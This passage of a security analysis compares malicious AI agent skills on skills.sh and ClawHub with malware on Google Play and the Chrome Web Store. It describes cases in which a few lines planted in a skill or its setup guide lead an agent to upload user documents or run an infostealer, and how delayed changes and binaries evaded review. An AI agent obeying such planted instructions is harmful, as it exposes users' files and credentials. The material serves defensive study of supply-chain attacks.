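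The 100% removal rate also doesn't account for removed skills that come back. Liu and colleagues leave tracking over time to future work, so if the publisher of the 85 brand skills had uploaded them all again under a new account a week later, the rate would be the same. When the team crawled again later in 2026, it found about 1.2 million skills, 12.6 times as many as before, and we can't infer anything about the new ones from the 157 removals.

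One of the 157 was a repackaged PowerPoint skill, which shows how little work a replacement can take. The attacker added three lines to a legitimate 484-line file, and those lines made the agent upload the user's documents to an outside server.

### The Paperclip clones

In July 2026 an attacker cloned all of a product's skills and left the copies harmless for the first few days. Li and colleagues described this campaign, and Zenity Labs reconstructed it almost day by day in *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*.

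On 2 July a GitHub user called karli-paperclip copied the full source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a new organisation named getpaperclipai (the real one is paperclipai). Three days later the copied skills appeared on skills.sh, still identical to the originals. On 11 July the attacker added a doctored setup guide in seven places. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks and sent the agent to the guide only when Paperclip needed installing. An agent that followed the guide downloaded and ran a program that collected passwords, cloud access keys and similar secrets.

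On the day of the change, the leading skill ranked eighth on the skills.sh trending list. Zenity noticed the family late on 1 August, and Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories the next day. The harmful version had been available for about 22 days.

Vercel's procedure should have caught the change. The doctored guide sat inside the skill folders, so their fingerprints changed on 11 July, and the next reported installation should have triggered a new review. Vercel's list of things to flag includes commands that download and run code without explanation. But the skills kept trending for three more weeks, so either the review didn't run or it passed the guide.

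The same attacker had much less success on PyPI, the main public archive of Python packages. The attacker published two packages there, on 13 and 20 July, that carried versions of the same infostealer. Researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. One difference is that outside researchers routinely watch new PyPI packages. Another is that the PyPI packages contained the malicious code, while on skills.sh a few lines of setup instructions in a secondary document fetched it from the attacker's server.

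The campaign's total of more than 1.7 million installations is the sum of several skills' counters. On 11 July the leading skill showed 7,800 installations and the six skills together showed 46,600, so the counters were nearly identical, as they would be if each installation added the whole set. By August individual skills showed close to 300,000 each. People may therefore have installed the set closer to 300,000 times than 1.7 million.

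Most of the 1.7 million installations probably came after the six skills had turned harmful. Even if the skills had together collected 46,600 installations on each of the six days before the change, the total would have been under 300,000. The attackers waited only a short time before adding the malware, although The Next Web described them as letting downloads build up first. Installing a skill did not by itself cause a theft, because the agent still had to open the setup guide and follow it. Zenity advises treating a machine as compromised if the malicious program ran, and investigating the rest.

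Fake installations may have helped the clones rise in the ranking. Within days of launching skills.sh, Vercel saw people inflating their installation counts, and it assigned an AI agent to look for signs such as installations that arrive evenly through the day and night. A person confirms each finding before Vercel acts on it. The clones passed this check too, either because their installations were real or because the fakes were convincing.

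Other parties have confirmed parts of this account. Amazon's security scanner and an independent researcher, Kamil Mańkowski, reported the PyPI packages to a public database of malicious software, and Vercel and GitHub removed what Zenity had reported. Zenity's wider claims rest on its own analysis, and the company sells security for AI agents. Zenity (2026) announced that it had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries, including one with more than 250,000 installations that had gone undetected for months. Its product page, *Your Skills Might Be Working For Someone Else*, describes those installations as 250,000 machines, but an install counter can't establish how many machines were involved.

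Zenity also traced one skill's installation command to hundreds of empty package names that someone had reserved for later use. If PyPI or a similar archive removed one package, whoever reserved the names would already have another ready.

In June 2026, the security firm AIR ran a test in which it got a harmless skill approved and later altered the outside content the skill relied on, without changing the repository (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*).

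### 487 repositories after the account had gone

AIR's next major finding was a real malware campaign, which it described on 26 November and named TrojanPony. The campaign had been running since July. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), the attacker published "improved" copies of popular skills for coding agents, including one called ponytail. The copies worked like the originals but also installed MopsStealer, a trojan that steals passwords from Windows machines. By 26 November the GitHub account that first published them no longer existed, but AIR still counted 487 public repositories that carried the same malware kit.

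A Chinese news report, IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), breaks the number down into 413 forks of the malicious skills, 51 repositories connected with a fake PC version of the game GTA VI, 20 legitimate repositories that the attacker had hijacked, and three fake AI desktop apps. Forks of skills made up about 85% of the total.

Deleting the original account removed one copy of the skills and left 413 forks. Bots made 50 forks of the fake game, but it is unclear who made the forks of the skills. If the attacker made them, they are ready to replace the deleted copy. If they belong to developers who wanted their own copy, GitHub would have to delete folders from hundreds of people who did nothing wrong. GitHub can find the forks easily enough because it tracks which repositories descend from which, but the indexes can only hide the forks they list.

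The 20 hijacked repositories all belonged to one developer, and one of them had 3,300 stars. The attacker stole the developer's GitHub access token and used it to add the malware under the developer's name. The attacker also added an automatic job that sent the repositories' stored secrets to a Telegram chat. Such secrets can give access to other accounts, which attackers may then use to publish more malware.

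High star counts did not mean a repository was safe either. Five of the malicious repositories had a combined 2,482 stars, a number AIR's researchers suspected had been inflated. SkillsMP's two-star minimum would have excluded any of the five only if the stars were very unevenly distributed among them.

In *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*, Zahn independently checked part of AIR's report. On 29 November, three days after the report, Zahn found the fake ponytail skill still listed on skills.sh, with an install command and a PASS from each of the three auditors. The listing carried the name of the deleted account, so the command may no longer have worked, but users would still have seen that three independent companies had passed the skill.

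The kit's design helps explain why it passed. The program that started the infection was a genuine, correctly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, which loaded a malicious file stored next to it. Claude's review on skills.sh reads text files, but the updater and the malicious file were compiled programs. A rule against skills containing compiled programs, similar to ClawHub's temporary ban on compiled Python files, would have stopped the kit. It would also reject a few legitimate skills, but their authors could ship readable scripts instead.

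The figure of 487 is AIR's own count, which outlets such as Hackread repeated. *TrojanPony Campaign Uses Notepad++ Updater to Spread MopsStealer* (Ahmed, 2026) attributes it to the firm's research lab. On 7 December, Socket, whose audit was one of the three passes, published *Over 3,500 GitHub Repositories Distribute Mops Stealer Through Fake Software Downloads* (Baskin, 2026), which mapped more than 3,500 repositories that spread the same stealer. This count covers many kinds of fake software, so it supports AIR's picture of a large operation on GitHub but doesn't confirm how many of the repositories contain skills.

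### Closed catalogues

An organisation can avoid open indexes by letting its agents install skills only from a closed catalogue, where somebody decides what goes in. For this reason, Hive Pro's *When Your AI Agent Hands You the Malware*, an advisory about a separate campaign called FakeGit, recommends an approved catalogue with internal review.

Some closed catalogues still depend on GitHub. Microsoft's *Plugin Marketplace* lets users browse curated catalogues hosted there, preview a skill's content and import it. It also fingerprints the content, so users can check with one click whether the source has changed.

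In a case like Paperclip, the fingerprint would be more useful than the curation, because a careful reviewer who looked at the cloned skills on 6 July would have found nothing wrong. An allowlist, which names the only items that an organisation's agents may install, can include either a whole repository or one exact version of a skill. Approving a repository also approves anything added to it later, whether by its owner or by a thief with the owner's stolen token. Approving an exact version stops a delayed attack by blocking every update until someone has read it. That much reading is manageable for 50 skills, but not for the 60,000 that Vercel's partners audit.

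Other closed catalogues keep their own copies. JFrog's *Skills repositories* describes a private registry, still in open beta, where a company's teams can publish and install skills through the same interface that ClawHub uses. A fork on GitHub gets into such a registry only if someone with permission to publish adds it, so an attacker who returns under a new name has to fool an employee again. This should reduce the number of malicious skills considerably, but the large crawls don't test it. Liu and colleagues excluded official, curated collections from their study, so it gives no share of malicious skills for closed catalogues.

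A private copy also survives takedowns elsewhere. If a company had imported the Paperclip clone on 12 July, the removals by Vercel and GitHub on 2 August would not have affected its copy. Its staff would have had to hear about the attack and delete the copy themselves.

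## Google Play: a returning malware family, repackaged apps and checks on developers

For nearly ten years, Google has been fighting a malware family that keeps returning to Google Play, the official app store for Android phones, even though the store is much stricter than ClawHub or skills.sh. Google hosts every app itself, analyses each one before release, charges publishers a fee and checks who they are. It can also reach installed copies through Google Play Protect, a scanner on the phone that looks for malicious apps and warns the owner about them. According to Google (2026), Play Protect now scans over 350 billion apps a day.

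### Joker's first three years

Most researchers call the family Joker, and Google calls it Bread. Google began tracking it in early 2017 and published an account of it in *PHA Family Highlights* (2020). Joker apps pose as cameras, wallpapers or horoscopes and secretly sign the phone's owner up for paid mobile services. Early versions sent a text message to a premium number, and the phone company added the charge to the owner's bill. Later versions opened the phone company's payment page and filled it in themselves. Phone companies checked that the request came from the customer's phone but not that the customer had made it, so the app could complete the purchase without the owner.

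Google removed about 1,700 different Joker apps from the store before anyone had downloaded them. That averages roughly three apps every two days over three years, but the attackers submitted them in bursts. They submitted up to 23 apps on the busiest days. At other times they submitted nothing new for a week or more, apparently because they had given up on a variant that Google kept catching.

The attackers often ran three or more variants at once, aimed at different phone companies or hiding their code in different ways. Two apps submitted on the same day could be nearly identical except that only one encrypted its text. If Google blocked one and missed the other, the attackers learned something about the scanner. Submitting many apps was therefore useful to them even when most of the apps failed.

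Google restricted which apps could send text messages and improved its detection, which led the attackers behind Joker to largely drop text-message fraud and make money through payment pages instead. Skill marketplaces have no similar restriction, because a skill can use whatever access the agent already has.

Some Joker apps started out harmless. The attackers built up users and a good record for the account, then added the fraud in an update. A few first versions already contained all the billing code except the line that started it. In other cases, the attackers' server sent useful responses only several days after the app was submitted, or only to phones on the networks they were targeting, so a reviewer testing earlier or on another network would have seen an ordinary camera app. Google responded to the delayed updates by analysing updates in the same way as new apps. This is less effective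 against a server that changes its behaviour, and ClawHub's daily rescans have the same weakness.

Early reviews of Joker apps were no help either. Many five-star comments such as "very beautiful" appeared just after release, and one-star complaints from real users came later.

Google caught the 1,700 apps in time, but it missed others. In 2019 researchers found 24 that people had installed more than 472,000 times, an average of about 20,000 installs per app, before Google took them down, according to TechRadar's *Joker malware on Google Play Store downloaded half a million times*. Those 24 apps account for all the installs in these figures.

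### Joker since 2020

Joker was back on the store within months of Google's account of it. In early September 2020, researchers found it in six apps with a total of 200,000 installs. ITPro's *Google removes 17 apps infected with evasive ‘Joker’ malware* reports that Google then removed 17 more after a warning from the security company Zscaler.

Exposure times for individual Joker apps are hard to find, but Bureau Veritas' *Joker Malware Strikes Again on Play Store* reports that two sticker apps went up on 29 March 2023 and came down on 4 and 5 April, after six and seven days. They had more than 15,000 downloads in total, but the attackers had probably generated most of these themselves, since nobody had left a comment. Another app lasted longer. *The Dark Knight Returns* (Ratajczak, 2024), an analysis for Poland's national computer emergency team, found Joker on 1 October 2024 in a beauty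 camera app with over 100,000 downloads, which was still on the store two weeks after its last update.

The most regular record comes from Doctor Web, a Russian antivirus company that reviews mobile malware every quarter. In the third quarter of 2025, it found dozens of Joker apps on Google Play. In the first quarter of 2026, the Joker apps that Doctor Web (2026) found there had at least 370,000 installs. In the third quarter, it found over 50 malicious apps on the store, most of them Joker.

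Joker still returns, and its attackers have added a second source of income. Some of the 2026 versions also route other people's internet traffic through the infected phone, and the attackers rent out the connection. They left one of their control servers without a password, so Doctor Web could read their statistics. By the end of August, the newer versions had infected over 187,000 devices, and the network had 93 active renters. This income doesn't depend on a phone company's payment page, so a fix by the phone companies would no longer be enough to make the attackers stop.

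It is less clear whether the same people keep returning. Trend Micro's *No Laughing Matter* argued in 2021 that the new samples might not all come from the same operators. It also noted that some malware operators stop once Google detects their apps, so those who continue after being caught many times are probably still making money. Both can be true, since a ban may deter the less committed attackers and leave a few who still find the fraud profitable, plus newcomers who reuse the code. It is also unclear whether the ClawHavoc lookalikes that Unit 42 found on ClawHub came from the original attackers.

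Other malware reaches Google Play as well, and the campaigns differ a lot in shape:

| Campaign | Apps | Installs or devices | Average per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals reported in August 2025, including the Anatsa banking trojan | 77 | over 19 million installs | about 247,000 |
| NoVoice, April 2026 | 50 | 2.3 million downloads | 46,000 |
| Fake-app adware, October 2026 | over 1,900 | over 500,000 devices | about 260 |

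The first row comes from Malwarebytes' *77 malicious apps removed from Google Play Store* (2025), the second from TechRepublic's *Android Alert* (2026) and the third from McAfee's *Uncovering a Large-Scale Fake Apps Adware Campaign on Google Play* (2026). The McAfee number may be low if it covers only devices the company can see. Even so, the adware campaign seems to take the opposite approach to the other two, spreading its users across many small apps. Losing one app hardly matters to an attacker who has 1,900 with a few hundred users each, but it matters a good deal to a campaign with 50 popular apps. To seriously disrupt the adware campaign, Google has to find the connection between its apps.

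Anatsa also came back. Kaspersky, another antivirus company, reported a PDF reader on Google Play that installed it in the second quarter of 2026, at least seven months after the removals in the table.

### Recognising a repackaged app

Signatures give Android app stores a clue, unavailable to skill marketplaces, that an app has been copied. Developers sign each app with a private key, and the app's package includes a certificate that identifies the key. A phone accepts an update only if its signature matches that of the installed version. Someone who copies a popular invoicing app and adds adware doesn't have the original developer's key, so they must sign the copy with a different one.

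A store can therefore search for pairs of apps with almost the same code but different certificates, since one of them is probably a copy. If the certificates match, the apps are probably versions from one developer. Certificates can also link accounts, because two supposedly unrelated publishers who sign with the same key almost certainly know each other.

A single fingerprint of a whole app can't identify near-copies, because changing one character of the code changes the fingerprint. Researchers instead divide the code into many pieces and fingerprint each one. If a copycat alters two of an app's 200 pieces and adds ten, the copy has 210 pieces, of which 198 are unchanged, so 94% of it matches the original. The comparison has to leave out standard components for advertising or payments, because many unrelated apps share them and would otherwise look like copies.

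The classic measurements of repackaging are more than ten years old. In *Detecting Repackaged Smartphone Applications in Third-Party Android Marketplaces*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2012) used piece-by-piece fingerprints and signing certificates to compare apps from six alternative stores with about 68,000 from Google's own. They concluded that 5% to 13% of the apps on the alternative stores were repackaged. In *Dissecting Android Malware*, Zhou and Jiang (2012) found that 86% of 1,260 malware samples were repackaged versions of legitimate apps. The first figure is the share of a store's apps that are copies and the second is the share of malware samples that are copies, so neither can be calculated from the other.

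In *A Measurement Study of Google Play*, Viennot, Garcia and Nieh (2014) collected over 1.1 million apps and found that about a quarter of the free ones duplicated the content of others. Most duplicates are probably not malicious, because app-building kits produce thousands of lookalikes for small businesses. Similarity is therefore a good reason to review an app, but not to remove it.

Doctor Web reported that apps with junk code added by NP Manager, a tool for modifying Android apps, made up 15.35% of everything its scanner detected on phones in the first quarter of 2026. The junk code scrambles an app's logic, which makes it harder for antivirus programs to recognise, and the same tool can get a modified app past signature checks. The figure does not update the earlier range of 5% to 13%, because Doctor Web counts detections on its users' phones, wherever the apps came from. It does suggest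 that attackers now routinely disguise modified apps, so a method that compares code would probably find fewer copies today than it did in 2012.

Skills have no signatures, so a marketplace can only compare the text of a copied skill with that of its original. But the text is readable, so a marketplace that matched the repackaged PowerPoint skill with its original could have shown a reviewer just the three added lines, which contained the whole attack.

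### What it takes to open an account

Before developers can publish on Google Play, Google charges them a one-time $25 fee and asks for a legal name, an address and identity documents. Companies must also supply a business registration number. In February, ClawHub asked only for a GitHub account more than a week old.

In November 2023 Google began requiring anyone with a new personal account to run a closed test of their app with at least 20 people for 14 days in a row before applying to publish it. Google cut the number to 12 in December 2024. The rule was meant to improve quality, but it also delays banned developers who return with a new personal account by at least two weeks. It doesn't cover older personal accounts or company accounts, which presumably makes those more attractive to buy. Passing the test also shows only that 12 accounts took part, not that 12 different people did.

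An organised attacker can prepare for any waiting period by keeping spare accounts ready. Google's rule on related accounts partly prevents this. When Google terminates a developer for serious violations, it may also terminate accounts it considers related and any new account the developer opens later, without refunding the fee. Google doesn't publish how it identifies related accounts, which makes the links harder for attackers to avoid but also harder for honest developers to dispute. Developers have complained for years of losing an account because a former colleague or contractor broke the rules on another.

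ClawHub has published no equivalent rule. Google's approach needs data such as payment details and identity documents, which a skill marketplace relying on GitHub logins mostly doesn't collect.

Attackers who can't open a developer account can buy one. In *Google Play threat market* (2023), Kaspersky studied offers on nine dark-web forums and found accounts for as little as $60 and usually no more than $200. These prices exceed Google's $25 registration fee, presumably because the accounts had already passed Google's checks under someone else's name.

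The account cost much less than the loader, which is the code that gets a malicious payload into an app on Google Play. Loaders cost between $2,000 and $20,000. Banning only the account therefore costs the attacker a small part of what they spent, while detection that makes the loader useless costs them far more. These prices are from 2019 to 2023, before the testing rule, so an account that is ready to publish may well cost more now.

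The balance is probably different for skills. The ClawHavoc attackers didn't need an expensive loader, because ClawHub had no review to get past at the time. Until scanners for prose are good enough that attackers must pay to get past them, the account may be most of what an attacker loses when a marketplace removes a malicious skill.

### Counting blocked apps

Google publishes yearly totals for Google Play. In 2025 it blocked over 1.75 million apps that broke its rules before they were published, and it banned more than 80,000 developer accounts that had tried to publish harmful apps. Çıtak (2026), in *Google prevented 1.75 million malicious apps from Play Store in 2025*, compares the first figure with 2.36 million the year before. Google's earlier reports fill in the rest:

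| Year | Apps blocked before publication | Developer accounts banned |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.43 million | 173,000 |
| 2023 | 2.28 million | 333,000 |
| 2024 | 2.36 million | 158,000 |
| 2025 | 1.75 million | 80,000 |

Google believes its AI-based defences caused the drop in 2025 by putting attackers off. This is plausible, but the totals can't confirm it, because they depend on how many bad apps people submit as well as on how many Google catches. Suppose attackers submitted 2.4 million bad apps in 2024 and 40,000 got through. If they submitted 1.76 million in 2025 and 10,000 got through, the store became cleaner. If they submitted 1.85 million and 100,000 got through, it became dirtier. Google would have published the same total, 1.75 million, in both cases.

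The totals also combine different kinds of violations, from banking trojans to misleading descriptions. Resubmissions inflate the totals, since an attacker who submits 23 versions of the same app in a day adds 23 to the count. The totals also leave out apps that passed review and were removed later. Patel (2026), in *Over 2 million apps pulled by Google and Apple*, reported that the two companies had deleted more than two million apps for policy violations despite the filters meant to stop them, though most of those apps were probably not malware.

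Google used to publish a figure that came closer to measuring how clean Play was. Its *Android Security & Privacy 2018 Year In Review* (2019) reported that 0.08% of devices that installed apps only from Google Play had a potentially harmful app. Devices that also installed apps from elsewhere were about eight times as likely to have one. The figure depends on Google's own definition of harmful and misses whatever Play Protect failed to recognise. Still, unlike the yearly count of blocked apps, it would fall if Google caught more malware and rise if it caught less. A skill marketplace could publish a similar figure if its install program reported which skills people still had installed.

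Apple's App Store charges developers more than Google Play does and relies more on human reviewers, who look at apps and updates before release. Developers pay $99 a year, so an attacker has to pay every year to keep an account in reserve. Apple reported that in 2024 it reviewed more than 7.7 million submissions and rejected 1.9 million of them. It also terminated over 146,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns and refused to enrol another 139,000 people or companies.

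These totals have the same weakness as Google's. Apple's count of refused enrolments is still useful for judging identity checks, since it suggests that nearly as many suspicious developers are refused at enrolment as lose an account later. Human review does not eliminate delayed attacks either. In the same year, Apple removed or rejected more than 17,000 apps that had looked like one thing to reviewers and then changed into another.

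### Identity checks for the whole phone

Until recently, developers banned from Google Play could still offer the same app on their own website or through another store. Google is now closing that route. In August 2025, Google (2025) announced that developers would have to verify their identity before people could install their apps from any source on a certified Android device. Certified devices are those that come with Google's own apps, which includes most Android phones outside China.

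To be verified, a developer must give Google an identity document, pay a fee, register each app's package name (the unique identifier Android uses for it) and prove that they hold the key that signs the app. The phone can then check at installation whether a verified developer has registered the app. Google began adding a new system service for this check to most Android devices in June 2026, according to its *Android developer verification* (2026).

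Android's developer verification rules took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. So far they apply to apps from seven participating stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, on devices with Android 7 or later (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). The global rollout starts in January 2027 with the same stores and will extend to all other sources over several months. By November, developers had registered millions of apps, which Google says make up over 99% of Android installs worldwide. The remainder is small but still matters to the developers of those apps (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*).

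Google's *Android developer verification* describes the programme as making it harder for bad actors "to repeatedly spread harm". Under the old arrangement, a ban from Google Play removed an attacker from only one channel. If Google refuses to register apps from someone it has caught, a ban could shut them out of every channel at once, and they would need a new verified identity to continue.

Some independent developers strongly oppose the programme. The Keep Android Open campaign objects that people bought Android phones on the understanding that they could install what they liked, and that Google is changing this after the sale. F-Droid, a catalogue of free and open-source Android apps, has called the requirement an existential threat. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sees such checks as a route to censorship, because a government that wanted an app removed would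 need to persuade only one company. Developers with a good reason to stay anonymous, such as dissidents who write privacy tools, are the most exposed.

Google has made three concessions. Students and hobbyists can open a limited distribution account without an identity document or a fee, and share apps with up to 50 devices, a limit Google raised from 20. Experienced users can install unregistered apps from a computer with Android's developer tools, or through what Google calls the advanced flow. In the advanced flow, according to Simons (2026) in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, the user turns on a setting in the developer options, unlocks the phone again, confirms that nobody is pressuring them, restarts it, waits 24 hours and then returns to allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely.

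Matthew Forsythe, who manages Android app safety at Google, told developers that this lets people accept the risk if they choose to, "while keeping critical guardrails in place against social engineering scams". The delay makes sense for that purpose, because a scammer posing as the victim's bank needs them to install something during the call, and few victims would still be on the line a day later. Keep Android Open answers that the real purpose is to stop people from finishing the process. It also points out that the check runs through Google Play Services, which Google can update without a new version of Android, so Google could tighten or withdraw the exception at any time. The three concessions don't really answer this objection, since they all depend on Google continuing to offer them.

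The campaign also argues that malware authors can simply register, and Google Play provides some evidence for this. In June 2026 Google wrote that most developers on Google Play were already verified, and in the following three months Doctor Web found more than 50 malicious apps there. Their publishers may have been unverified, or may have used bought or stolen accounts or somebody else's documents. In any of these cases, identity checks were not enough to keep Joker out of Google Play, the store that had used them longest.

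Verification may still make each return harder, but the data to judge this doesn't exist yet. The rules have applied for about two months in four countries, and Google has published how many apps developers have registered, but not how many banned developers have failed to get back in.

The limited accounts are the part that skill marketplaces could copy most easily, because they don't require developers to identify themselves. Each account can publish to at most 50 devices. That is enough for a hobbyist sharing an app with friends, but an attacker would need 10,000 accounts to reach the 500,000 devices in the adware campaign that McAfee reported.

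## The Chrome Web Store: slow detection, clones and extensions that change hands

Google also runs the Chrome Web Store, the main source of extensions for its Chrome browser. Extensions are small programs that add features such as ad blocking or translation. Google checks each one before publishing it, as it does with phone apps. Extensions are more like agent skills than phone apps are, because they run inside a browser where the user is already logged in to their email and bank. With the right permissions, an extension can read and change the pages the user opens.

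### Gone in minutes or up for years

The most detailed inside account of the store's review is eleven years old. *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) describes WebEval, the system Google built to find malicious extensions. WebEval automatically analysed an extension's code and behaviour and considered the developer's reputation, and human experts reviewed suspicious cases. Its recall, the share of malicious extensions it caught, was 96.5%. Over three years Google detected 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly a tenth of all submissions, and removed half of them within 25 minutes of their creation.

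Google was removing the typical malicious extension in less than half an hour. But fewer than 100 malicious extensions, about 1% of the malware, escaped immediate detection and infected more than 50 million Chrome users.

Outside researchers have since measured the store without Google's help. Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, used data from ChromeStats, which has copied the store's listings daily since July 2020. They studied "security-noteworthy" extensions, which contain malware, break the store's policies or have an exploitable security flaw. Their data included 10,426 extensions that Google had removed for malware. Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024), in *Did I Vet You Before?*, crawled the store daily for four years and collected 366,617 extensions, along with the reason Google recorded for each takedown.

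| Source | Malicious extensions covered | Measured from | Time until removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagpal and colleagues | All that Google detected in three years | Creation | Half within 25 minutes |
| Hsu and colleagues | Removed between July 2020 and May 2023 | Last update | 380 days on average |
| Moreno and colleagues | Crawled between March 2020 and March 2024 | Release of the offending version | 282 days for the median extension |

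These figures are compatible because a crawler that visits once a day will miss most extensions that Google removes within 25 minutes. The two later studies therefore mainly describe malware that got past the first check. They show that malware which survives the first day tends to stay in the store for most of a year, but they can't show whether Google's review has improved or declined since 2015.

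Hsu and colleagues call their 380 days a lower bound, because an extension may have been malicious before its last update. But the figure could also be an overestimate. Older extensions could load code from the developer's server, so one last updated in 2019 might have turned malicious in 2022 without an update. The longest case, TeleApp, was last updated in December 2013 and stayed in the store until Google removed it for malware in June 2022. It is hard to know for how much of those eight and a half years it was harmful.

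Malicious extensions were also more popular than harmless ones, averaging 27,000 users against 11,000. Together they had 280 million users, although someone with two malicious extensions counts twice. The store counts browsers that contacted Google's update servers in the past seven days, so its figures measure exposure better than the install counters on skills.sh, which never go down when people delete a skill.

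### Copies of extensions that Google had already removed

Moreno and colleagues built a tool called SimExt to find out whether Google learns from its takedowns. It lists an extension's settings and the browser functions it calls, then uses a small language model to turn the list into numbers. Extensions that behave alike get similar numbers, so the tool can group them even when their code differs. It was right on 83% of the 220 pairs that the team had checked by hand.

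SimExt found 6,444 groups in which Google had taken down at least one extension. The team classed 86% of the 100,957 extensions in these groups as republished, meaning that they resembled an extension Google took down and had a later publication date. Moreno and colleagues conclude that the store has no rule for blocking lookalikes of extensions it has removed.

This is the largest measurement of repetition in any of these stores, but malicious resubmission accounts for only part of the 86%. If an attacker uploads 300 copies in one afternoon and Google removes the first a month later, the other 299 may count as republished, although none of them came back after a removal. Most of the copies weren't malware either. In the 65 largest groups, 83% of the extensions changed the new-tab page, usually to show wallpaper of a celebrity, car or film. Google labelled about 1,600 of the 44,000 extensions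 in these groups as malware and removed most of the rest for lesser violations.

Google dealt with the wallpaper extensions fairly well once it had a rule against them. In June 2021 it banned developers from publishing several extensions with highly similar functions, citing wallpaper extensions as an example. By March 2024 almost all of those in the largest groups were gone. Moreno and colleagues suggest that they were easy to find because their names contained words like "wallpaper" or "new tab". A skill marketplace can't rely on similar names, because an attacker can give each copy a different function.

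SimExt also found 17,021 similar extensions still in the store, which the team treats as possible misses by Google. The true number of misses is probably much lower. The largest groups contain about 2,400 of these extensions, and the team couldn't judge about 1,500 of those without further inspection. These 1,500 fall into four kinds, including kiosk apps built with Google's own app-building tool.

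Hsu and colleagues used a stricter test, grouping extensions only if their scripts were practically identical, and found 3,270 groups. In 321 of them, every extension was security-noteworthy, so removing any one could have led reviewers to the rest. One group contained nine screenshot tools that shared a script. Google removed one on 20 January 2023, another on 11 February and a third on 17 March, although none of the three had changed in the meantime. Hsu and colleagues infer that Google's reviewers weren't comparing code.

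As with Android apps, identical code is not enough to justify a takedown. The largest group of 1,397 extensions shared a few lines that the developers had probably copied from a tutorial. In another group, a harmless extension had the same code as a malicious one but lacked the permissions to use the dangerous part. Its developer could make it malicious by changing a few words in its settings file, so reviewers would do better to watch such an extension than to remove it.

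Google was also slow to act against the publishers. By May 2023 it had removed 1,041 extensions for malware from one developer, listed as newtabexperience.com, which still had 434 in the store. Hsu and colleagues found 30 developers with more than 100 malicious extensions each. Google's policy is to suspend accounts for repeated violations, but Moreno and colleagues found that 663 of the 6,156 publishers with more than one takedown still had a suspicious extension online. The other 5,493 had none left, so Google may have suspended many of them.

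Suspending every repeat offender would still leave most of the suspicious extensions, because repeat offenders published only 1,896 of the 17,021, or 11%. The rest came from accounts with at most one takedown, and some of those accounts may belong to people Google had already banned under another name. In the 65 largest groups, 6,200 accounts published the 44,000 extensions, an average of seven each, so banning one account at a time would have been slow.

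### Detectors that go out of date

*It's not Easy* (Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues, 2025) tested whether machine learning can find the malware that Google's review misses. The team trained three detectors on 7,140 extensions that Google had removed as malware and 63,598 presumed harmless ones. The detectors correctly classified 98% of the examples held back from training. The team then ran them on 35,462 unlabelled extensions from 2023.

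The detectors flagged more than 1,000 extensions. Rosenzweig and colleagues checked about a fifth of those by hand and confirmed 68 as malicious, which suggests that roughly a third of all the flagged extensions were. Together, the 68 had more than 13 million users, and all had passed Google's review.

False alarms explain much of the drop from the laboratory result. A detector that wrongly flags just under 2% of harmless extensions will raise up to 700 false alarms in a collection of 35,000, however good it is at spotting malware. The rest of the drop is probably due to concept drift, where new malicious extensions stop resembling the old ones. The team confirmed the drift by training detectors on older extensions and testing them on later ones over a simulated four years. Clones may also have inflated the laboratory result. The team split its examples at random, so if the malware included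 many near-copies, as Hsu's data from the same service did, some of the test examples would have been copies of extensions in the training set.

Antivirus products did worse. Moreno and colleagues searched VirusTotal, which also scans ClawHub's skills, for 5,647 extensions that Google had labelled as malware. VirusTotal had no record of 95% of them, and its engines flagged 83 of the 270 it did have. Moreno and colleagues suspect that Google removes malicious extensions without sharing the files with other security companies. If so, an attacker could submit a removed file to another browser's store, and that store would have no warning. Skill marketplaces could avoid this by sharing fingerprints of the skills they remove.

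Attackers also adapt to the review process. Google looks more closely at extensions that ask for access to every website. Hsu and colleagues found that this request was common among harmless extensions but not among malicious ones, which instead tended to list many Google addresses one by one. A quarter of the malicious extensions listed 198 or more addresses. Hsu and colleagues think the developers did this to avoid the closer review.

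Under Manifest V3, the current version of Chrome's extension format, Google requires an extension to contain all its code and bars it from downloading more. Skills can also load material from elsewhere, and the same rule would have kept out ClawHub's `money-radar`, whose product list could be changed. Enforcing the rule for skills would be harder, though, because an agent can read web pages as part of its ordinary work.

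The change has also taken years. Google introduced V3 in November 2020 and stopped accepting new extensions in the old format in January 2022, but by September 2025 only 76.8% of the extensions in the store had moved to V3. Malware authors adapted faster than most developers. In Moreno's data, 40% of the extensions labelled as malware already used V3, a higher share than among extensions removed for other reasons.

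### Extensions that change hands

A developer who has lost interest in an extension can sell it on an auction site such as Flippa. According to the technology site Make Tech Easier, transferring the extension takes little more than filling in a Google form. The new owner keeps the permissions that users granted to the previous owner, and the only visible sign of the sale is that the developer details on the store's page change.

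QuickLens, an extension for searching with Google's image-recognition tool, became malicious soon after it changed owners. The Hacker News (2026) reports that its developer offered it for sale on 11 October 2025, two days after publishing it. The store's page showed a new owner on 1 February 2026. Sixteen days later, about 7,000 users received a malicious update. According to TechRepublic's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Deliver Malware, Steal Crypto Wallets*, the update removed the security headers from every page they visited. These headers tell the browser, among other things, which scripts to trust. Removing them let the attackers run their own scripts on any site, which they used to target cryptocurrency wallets.

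Google removed QuickLens from the store. ShotBird, a screenshot extension with 800 users from the same original developer, also turned malicious after an apparent sale. It was still in the store when The Hacker News published its report in March.

The security news site SC Media notes that the QuickLens update asked for new browser permissions. A store can detect such requests automatically, and a new owner who asks for more access within three weeks of taking over deserves human review. ClawHub would have less information to check, because most skills declare no permissions.

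The browser-security company LayerX saw the same sequence in a group of extensions. Each behaved harmlessly until its listed owner changed, and soon afterwards an update added code that took instructions from a newly created server. Earlier versions did not contain this code, so a more careful review before the sale would not have helped. LayerX concluded from the timing that one organised campaign was behind them all.

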